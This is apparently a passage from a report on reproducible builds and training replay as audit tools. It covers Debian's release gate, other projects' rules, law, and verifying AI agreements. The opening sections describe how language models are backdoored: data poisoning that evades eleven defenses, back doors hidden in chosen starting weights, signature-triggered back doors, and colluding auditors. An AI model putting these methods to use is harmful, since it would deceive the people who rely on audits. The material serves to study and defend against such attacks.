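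Review can fail even when the reviewer knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model write short answers to general questions under a hidden instruction to favor, for example, the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer in which they could detect a reference to the country. The remaining answers looked harmless (one just converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit), but other models that trained on them became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as a favorite. None of the 11 defenses the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped the attack, including one in which a model knew exactly how the attack worked and one that rewrote every answer. Tests of the trained models sometimes revealed that something was wrong.

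This attack probably needs much more poisoned data than the 250 documents above. Its strength depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, and in the main tests all of them were.

There is also a limit to how well poisoned data can hide a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret rule by labeling examples according to whether they should trigger the back door. Anyone else with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so Kaneko concludes that no such rule can be easy to plant but practically impossible to reconstruct. This helps an auditor only if they already suspect a back door and can collect examples that trigger it. The proof doesn't cover back doors that enter through the random numbers.

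### Starting weights that hide a back door

A provider normally draws a network's starting weights at random. If an auditor replays the training from the declared starting weights, a matching result doesn't show whether the provider drew those weights at random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some simple networks, a provider can hide a back door just by choosing the starting weights.

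In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model that decides on loans. The contractor wants to be able to turn a refusal into an approval by making small changes to the application. Write the application as a list of numbers, x. The network computes many features of it:

feature i = cos(2π(g(i)·x + b(i)))

Here g(i) is a list of random numbers the same length as x, g(i)·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and b(i) is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves g(i) and b(i) fixed and adjusts only how much each feature counts toward a total. The sign of that total determines the loan decision.

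A dishonest contractor picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each g(i) so that g(i)·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application's numbers x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. For example, if g(i)·x + b(i) is 0.1, the feature is cos(36°), or 0.81. After a shift of exactly half a turn, the sum is 0.6 and the feature is cos(216°), or −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

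Anyone who knows k can confirm this easily, but to everyone else the g(i) look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from one trained honestly, even if it is given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

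An exact replay accepts this model because the contractor ran the declared training on the declared data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could demand proof of every step and still receive the back door.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. The researchers have a similar result for a second network of this type under a different assumption. Training a large language model normally changes all its weights, and they left open whether a back door in the starting weights could survive that training. The result is a good reason to control the random numbers, but it isn't evidence that anyone can plant such a back door in a language model.

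Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to control the random numbers. The client can supply them, the contractor can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. A public source such as drand could also supply a seed, provided the contractor commits to the data, code and settings before the draw.

If a standard generator turns a seed into the initial weights, this attack should fail even when the provider chooses the seed. The provider could no longer set the weights directly, and it would have practically no chance of finding a seed that gives thousands of them the right pattern. But it could still train with a thousand seeds and keep the model it likes best. Drawing the seed publicly prevents this only if the provider can't abandon a run, blame a hardware failure and draw again, so the log should include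 abandoned runs.

Public randomness does not protect against poisoned data. It also doesn't help with the starting weights in fine-tuning, because those come from an existing model that needs its own audit. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is harder when the provider is also the expert who chooses the training method.

### Auditors with the same blind spot

If ten rebuilders had compiled xz from the release archive under Debian's conditions, their builds would have matched and all contained the back door. Rebuilders who share Thompson's compiler would likewise get matching builds with a back door.

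An auditor can also lie. Xia and colleagues assume that the provider and the auditor don't collude, and neither hashes nor random sampling can prevent collusion. Exact replay reduces the number of honest auditors a client needs. If five auditors check a public training run and four of them are dishonest, the fifth can publish the mismatch, and anyone with the record can confirm it. When the data and weights are secret, outsiders can't repeat the check and have to decide whom to believe. In that case, a client could wait until the provider has sealed the record before choosing an auditor, and keep a second auditor in reserve.

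Even honest auditors may see only what the provider chose to record. Xia and colleagues tested this by leaving hashes out of their records. A provider could swap the base model unnoticed if the record lacked the hash that identifies the training specification, and could train on data it had never committed to if the record lacked the hash of each batch. Their main prototype includes both hashes but doesn't prove that each batch came from the client's dataset, so the client has to check that separately.

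### Has a rebuild or replay ever caught an attack?

In March 2022, Lamb asked the Reproducible Builds mailing list whether anyone knew of a real case in which reproducible builds had exposed something malicious (*Call for real-world scenarios prevented by RB practices*). As of early December 2026, there still seems to be no confirmed public case of an attack that a rebuild or replay caught first.

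Rebuilds and replays have caught many accidental faults, including the ones Drexel and colleagues found in Certbot packages and those in machines at ByteDance. They have also detected cheating in experiments where the researchers ran the game cheats and planted the false training steps themselves.

This record is hard to interpret. Few people check rebuilt software before they install it, and hardly anyone replays training, so there have been few chances to catch an attacker. Reproducible builds may also have deterred some attacks, which would leave no trace. The case for replay as a security measure therefore rests on experiments and on attacks that it should have exposed, such as the one on SolarWinds.

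### Which checks expose which changes

The table assumes that the auditor replays the affected step and gets exact results.

| Hidden change | Result of the replay | What would expose or prevent the change |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder swaps a source file during the build | Mismatch, if the rebuilder has the original source | The rebuild itself |
| A release archive has code that the repository lacks | Match, if everyone builds from the archive | A second build from the repository under the same packaging conditions |
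| A compiler inserts a back door | Match, if everyone uses that compiler | Diverse double-compiling |
| An administrator changes a setting and restores it without logging either change | Match | Attestation of the setting while it was changed, or access controls that force a log entry |
| A provider trains on data it didn't declare | Normally a mismatch | The replay itself |
| The declared data contain poisoned documents | Match | Data review and tests of the model, though both can miss it |
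| A provider picks starting weights that hide a back door | Match | A publicly drawn seed, committed to in advance |
| The server runs a different model from the one replayed | Match | Attestation, or repeating the server's answers with a declared seed |

### What replay adds to a review

A replay can't show whether the inputs are safe, but it makes reviewing them worthwhile, because an exact rebuild with clean tools shows that the file users install was built from the source that reviewers read. Drexel and colleagues therefore recommend combining reproducible builds with independent, thorough and regular audits of the source.

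Replay can expose some model back doors that testing can't. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one kind that works with any model. The attacker adds a part to the network that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Only someone with the secret key can make such a signature, so no realistic amount of testing would find an input that triggers the back door. Replaying the declared training would expose it, because that training doesn't produce the extra part.

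Replay is also useful after somebody discovers a back door. Investigators who know the trigger can search the declared data for it and replay the training without the documents they find, as in machine unlearning. If the back door disappears, those documents probably caused it. This search is much less useful if nobody knows whether the provider trained on the declared data.

The argument is weaker when reviewers can't recognize the harm, as with the innocent-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used. The auditor could ask the provider to declare how it generated the answers, then regenerate them with the declared prompts and seeds. If the provider had left the instruction to favor the United Kingdom out of its declaration, many of the answers would differ. This only works for data that a model wrote and somebody recorded, so it can't help with text that the provider collected from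 the web.

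## Rules that make a matching replay a condition of release

A publisher can run the check itself before each release, rather than leaving it to users, and hold back anything that doesn't match. Debian, one of the oldest and largest Linux distributions, began doing this in May 2026.

### Debian's check on new packages

Debian's maintainers upload new versions of their packages to a collection called unstable. Debian's own machines compile them, and a program called britney copies them into testing, the collection that will become the next stable release, Debian 14 or "forky". britney copies only versions that pass a series of automatic checks. In *bits from the release team* (2026), Paul Gevers announced on May 10 that reproducibility had become one of those checks the day before. britney now blocks:

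- a new package that Debian's rebuilder can't reproduce
- a new version of a package already in testing, if it regresses in reproducibility.

Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* defines a regression in britney's other checks as a case where the version in testing passes and the one in unstable fails. Suppose version 5 of a program is in testing and rebuilds identically, but version 6 doesn't. Version 6 then waits in unstable while testing users keep version 5.

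Packages that already failed before May can stay. The release team holds that all packages must be reproducible, but it doesn't yet treat an old failure as a bug serious enough to remove a package (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Levsen and others are considering a target of no unreproducible packages for the release after forky.

The release team had earlier decided against blocking regressions. Gevers (2023) gave two reasons in *Re: Bits from the Release Team*. Maintainers might avoid making their packages reproducible because they could not go back, and faults in the testing machines would hurt only the maintainers whose packages had been passing. The 2026 rule partly addresses the first point, because a new package has to match from the start. But the maintainer of an old package that has never matched still has some reason to leave it alone, since it is not blocked now but might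 be if it became reproducible and later broke.

A maintainer who can't fix a package can ask for an exception. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, tells them to file a bug report with the release team and explain why. The team can also exempt whole groups of packages, as it does for the small packages that Debian's installer uses, or ignore the results for one type of processor.

Levsen and other Debian developers run the rebuilding service, reproduce.debian.net. Like Arch's rebuilders, it copies the original build conditions from the record made by Debian's build machine. This test is easier to pass than a variation test, which Debian also runs. Gevers defends the choice on the grounds that users need to know whether the files they install can be reproduced. The comparison leaves out the separate debugging packages, so a failure report sometimes shows only that an identifier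 differs, and the maintainer has to look elsewhere for the cause.

Five or six groups run rebuilders for Debian, but britney relies on this one service. Levsen asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and invited them to run more rebuilders. He plans to publish and compare the rebuilders' results through transparency logs. Until then, an attacker who controlled both Debian's build machine and this rebuilder could get a tampered package past the check.

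### How many packages pass

Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, repeated a widely reported pass rate of 98.29% for forky's architecture-independent packages, which are the same for every type of processor. The accompanying counts, 23,371 passes and 414 failures, give 98.26%. The difference is about seven packages, probably because someone read the percentage and the counts at slightly different times. Levsen's slides from the same week have 98.3% and 419 failures.

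A few days later, Sibaud added figures for each processor type. The last column of the table is the share of packages that passed, counting only packages with a result.

| Packages in forky | Passed | Failed | Published rate | Passes among results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-independent | 23,371 | 414 | 98.29% | 98.26% |
| amd64 (Intel and AMD) | 17,584 | 453 | 97.49% | 97.49% |
| arm64 | 17,484 | 398 | 97.77% | 97.77% |
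| ppc64el | 15,877 | 473 | 90.67% | 97.11% |
| riscv64 | 15,902 | 314 | 90.69% | 98.06% |

The low rates for ppc64el and riscv64 are misleading because their totals include packages that had no result, about 1,160 on ppc64el and 1,320 on riscv64. The rebuilder presumably hadn't reached them yet. Among packages with a result, riscv64 had a higher pass rate than amd64.

Debian users can check whether their installed packages are reproducible with a small program called debian-repro-status. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not.

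Since May, Debian's rebuilder has added an eighth type of processor, loong64. Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, expects it to take a few more years for all of the roughly 42,000 source packages in a release to match on all eight. Neither the May nor the July report from the Reproducible Builds project gives the number of packages that britney has blocked or exempted, so it is hard to judge how much effect the rule has had.

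A package that passes can also fail a later rebuild. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes an Arch Linux user who rebuilt the text-search program grep and got a different file, although Arch's rebuilder listed grep as reproducible. The build downloads translations from another site, and these had changed. The user suggested retesting packages that had passed, at longer and longer intervals. britney's rule has the same weakness, since it tests a package around the time of its release.

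### Bitcoin Core, F-Droid and Swiss voting software

Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node, has a stricter rule that involves more people. A tampered copy could steal coins irreversibly, so the developers don't want users to depend on any one person's computer. Volunteers each compile the release from the same source, using Guix to keep the build tools identical, and publish a signed list of their hashes. At least six people must get matching results before publication, according to the release instructions. Apple and Microsoft require their own signatures on programs, so the volunteers compare the unsigned files first, then attach the signatures and compare again. Anyone who downloads the program can check it against the lists from builders they trust.

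F-Droid, the catalogue of free Android apps, normally compiles each app itself and signs the result with its own key. If a developer wants users to get the developer's own signed file, F-Droid compiles the source, compares the two files, and publishes the developer's file only if they match. A separate verification server later rebuilds published apps and posts the results. F-Droid's *Reproducibility status for 2026 Football Fixtures Widget* (2026), for example, lists one successful rebuild in August. The server uses F-Droid's standard build environment, so a fault in the environment could affect both copies.

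In the F-Droid study mentioned earlier, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as identical (Reproducible Builds, 2026). They could still compile 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of all the versions matched again. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A rule that requires a match at release should therefore also require somebody to keep the old tools and libraries.

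The Swiss Federal Chancellery's 2022 ordinance on electronic voting requires reliable and verifiable compilation and deployment of the voting software. Cantons that run online votes must be able to show that the program on the servers was compiled faithfully from the source code that the public and independent experts have examined. Swiss Post, which supplies the system, compiles it in front of observers and publishes the hashes. Because the source code is public, outsiders can compile it themselves and compare the hashes. A canton needs federal approval to offer online voting and could lose that approval if it fails this requirement.

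| Rule | What has to match | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | The distributed package and a rebuild from its recorded conditions | One rebuilding service within Debian | A new package or a regression stays out of testing, unless it gets an exception |
| Bitcoin Core | The hashes from several people's builds | Volunteers with separate machines and keys | The developers delay the release |
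| F-Droid, for developers' own signed apps | The developer's file and F-Droid's build | F-Droid | F-Droid doesn't publish the developer's file |
| Swiss online voting | The installed program and the examined source | Observers of the official build, and anyone who repeats it | The canton may not get approval |

Of these, only the Swiss rule also covers installation.

### Signed build records without a rebuild

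SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework for software security, instead requires provenance, a record of where a file came from, including its source and the build service that produced it. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to sign it. At level 3, the service also has to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts.

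The framework's developers consider independent rebuilding a good way to support such a record but don't require it. Some builds are hard to make identical, and outsiders can't rebuild closed-source software. A build service can sign a record in both cases.

The user then has to trust the build service. If intruders compromised it as they did SolarWinds' build server, it could put a valid signature on a record naming the original source. Level 3 isolation makes this harder for someone who controls only one project's build, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the service.

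PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, shows what has to be in place before anyone can require a match. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, lists the gaps:

- Packages don't record which source code they came from.
- Ready-to-install packages, called wheels, can include a list of the tools that built them, but packages of source code have no place for one.
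- The build tools don't yet fill in such a list automatically.

The first gap causes a lot of work. Reproducible Builds summarizes a study of 2,984 popular packages in which researchers tried to match each release to a point in the project's public history. The version labels that developers put on their source seemed to work for 85% of the packages. For the other 15%, a reviewer would have had to review more than 10.3 million changes. Comparing the contents of the files instead cut that number to fewer than 65,000.

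Few Python packages today would pass a strict rule requiring identical rebuilds. In another study in the same summary, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues examined 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published wheels. The researchers then wrote a program to remove differences it can classify as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% for the first tool and 78.9% for the second. This helps, but users then have to trust the program's rules for what counts as harmless, which is the problem Wheeler warned about.

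Cannon wants trusted organizations to tell PyPI when they have reproduced a file, and PyPI to display the result. Installers could then prefer reproduced files. He insists that reproducibility be a perk, not a requirement, because he doesn't want to shame volunteers whose tools don't support it. That seems right for now, since fewer than one wheel in five matches.

### Laws on changes to deployed products

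Legal rules on updates mostly concern how a change affects a product's safety or security, and a manufacturer can comply without anyone repeating the change.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product's security regularly, distribute updates securely, and list at least the product's top-level software components. The product must also protect its programs and settings against unauthorized changes. If an update is a "substantial modification", meaning it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose, the product needs a new conformity assessment. For most products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. A reproducible build could be useful evidence that an update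 wasn't altered, but the act doesn't require one.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications. A log might show that a hiring system rejected an applicant on a certain date, but it doesn't have to include the random seed, the batch size or anything else that would let an auditor repeat the decision. Colin Winter, in a message quoted by Reproducible Builds, points out that the article also doesn't require that an outsider be able to verify that a stored log is unaltered.

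Other articles require the provider to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime in its technical documentation, and require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning after its release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one. Authorities can get access to training data and, under stricter conditions, to source code. They could try to use these to replay a training step, but the act doesn't require the provider to keep the checkpoints and exact settings the replay would need.

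In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Suppose a program finds tumors in scans from two types of scanner, and the plan allows retraining for a third. If the retrained program passes the tests in the protocol, the maker can release it without a new application. The tests show how well the new program detects tumors, but not whether the maker trained it on the declared scans.

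| Rule | Records | Testing | Approval | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Technical documentation and a list of components | Regular security tests | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Not required |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Event logs and a description of changes | Tests before release, and monitoring afterward | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification, except for planned changes | Not required |
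| US device change plans | Documentation of each change | The tests in the approved protocol | The FDA approves the plan in advance | Not required |

### Repeating declared training under an AI agreement

Several researchers have proposed replay as a way to enforce agreements between countries, for example a rule that nobody trains a model above a certain size without safety tests. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit set out a design that works roughly as follows:

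1. Countries keep track of the specialized chips that large training runs need.
2. From time to time, each chip stores a hash of the model weights in its memory.
3. The company keeps a record of each run, with its data, settings and checkpoints.
4. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the company has to show which declared run each hash belongs to.
5. The inspectors replay parts of those runs to check that the records are genuine.

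The stored hashes help with missing entries, because a company can't hide a run by leaving it out of its records if the chips still hold traces of it. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret run. If each of the 1,000 still holds a hash from that run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample can't include undeclared chips, so the design also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

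To replay a training step, inspectors need its weights and data, but these are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a government may also want to protect them. Shavit suggests doing the replay in a data center that both sides trust, so that only the result leaves the building. Both sides then need to inspect its machines thoroughly, the inspected country to check that they can't leak the model and the inspectors to check that nobody has rigged them to report a match.

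Later designs add other evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A country could then check a declared computation against evidence from outside the company's own records. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested, and that they need safeguards against abuse.

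The emulators that Cankaya and Badash and colleagues built in 2026 might eventually make the shared data center easier to set up, because inspectors could use simpler machines that both sides have examined instead of stocking the latest AI chips.

An agreement would also need a rule for mismatches, since faulty machines like the ones at ByteDance could make an honest company fail the check. Before accusing anyone, inspectors should at least repeat the step and try to find the operation where the results first differ.

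### Should a match be compulsory?

The best argument for a requirement is that voluntary reproducibility is unreliable. Malka and colleagues found that packages in the Nix collection mostly became reproducible by accident, and a single change to pip broke thousands of them at once. A rule like Debian's catches such a change in the first affected release, when its author probably still remembers it. The rule also makes each mismatch more informative. If someone tampers with the build of a package that normally matches, the rebuild fails and britney holds the package back. Tampering with one of the 453 amd64 packages that already fail would cause no new alarm, which is a good reason to keep the list of exceptions short and public.

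The work required is a serious objection, but how serious depends on the system. Debian's developers worked on reproducibility for 12 years and fixed 4,347 related bugs before making it a condition of release. Much of that work is already done for a new software project, but not for AI training. Open-1B's run took more than five times as long as ordinary training, and a law that required every developer to train this way would be hard to justify on present evidence. A narrower rule could require developers to keep the seeds, data order and checkpoints, so that an auditor with the same hardware could replay a sample of the training.

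Closed-source software could be checked too, because a trusted outside organization could do the rebuild and publish only the hashes, as Wheeler suggested. The Swiss rule also makes the source public, which is reasonable for elections but probably too much to ask of every company that sells software.

Requiring a match before release is harder to justify for security fixes, because delaying an urgent fix leaves users exposed to a known vulnerability in order to protect them from tampering that probably hasn't happened. Updates to Debian's current stable release don't go through britney, and they match less often. In Levsen's figures, 82.7% of the amd64 packages in the security collection passed, and 15 source packages failed. The numbers are small, but a strict rule would have held up those fixes or forced the release team to excuse them. A better rule would let a fix go out at once and require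 a matching rebuild within, say, a week. Someone with control of the build server could exploit that week, so the publisher should announce every use of the exception and withdraw the update if nobody can reproduce it.

The objection that a matching replay can give false assurance is correct. britney's new check would have let the xz back door through, and Levsen acknowledges in the slides that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. The danger is that a project will stop reviewing code because its packages are marked as reproducible. Publishers can reduce this danger by stating next to the mark which source they compared, who rebuilt it and when, instead of calling the package "verified".
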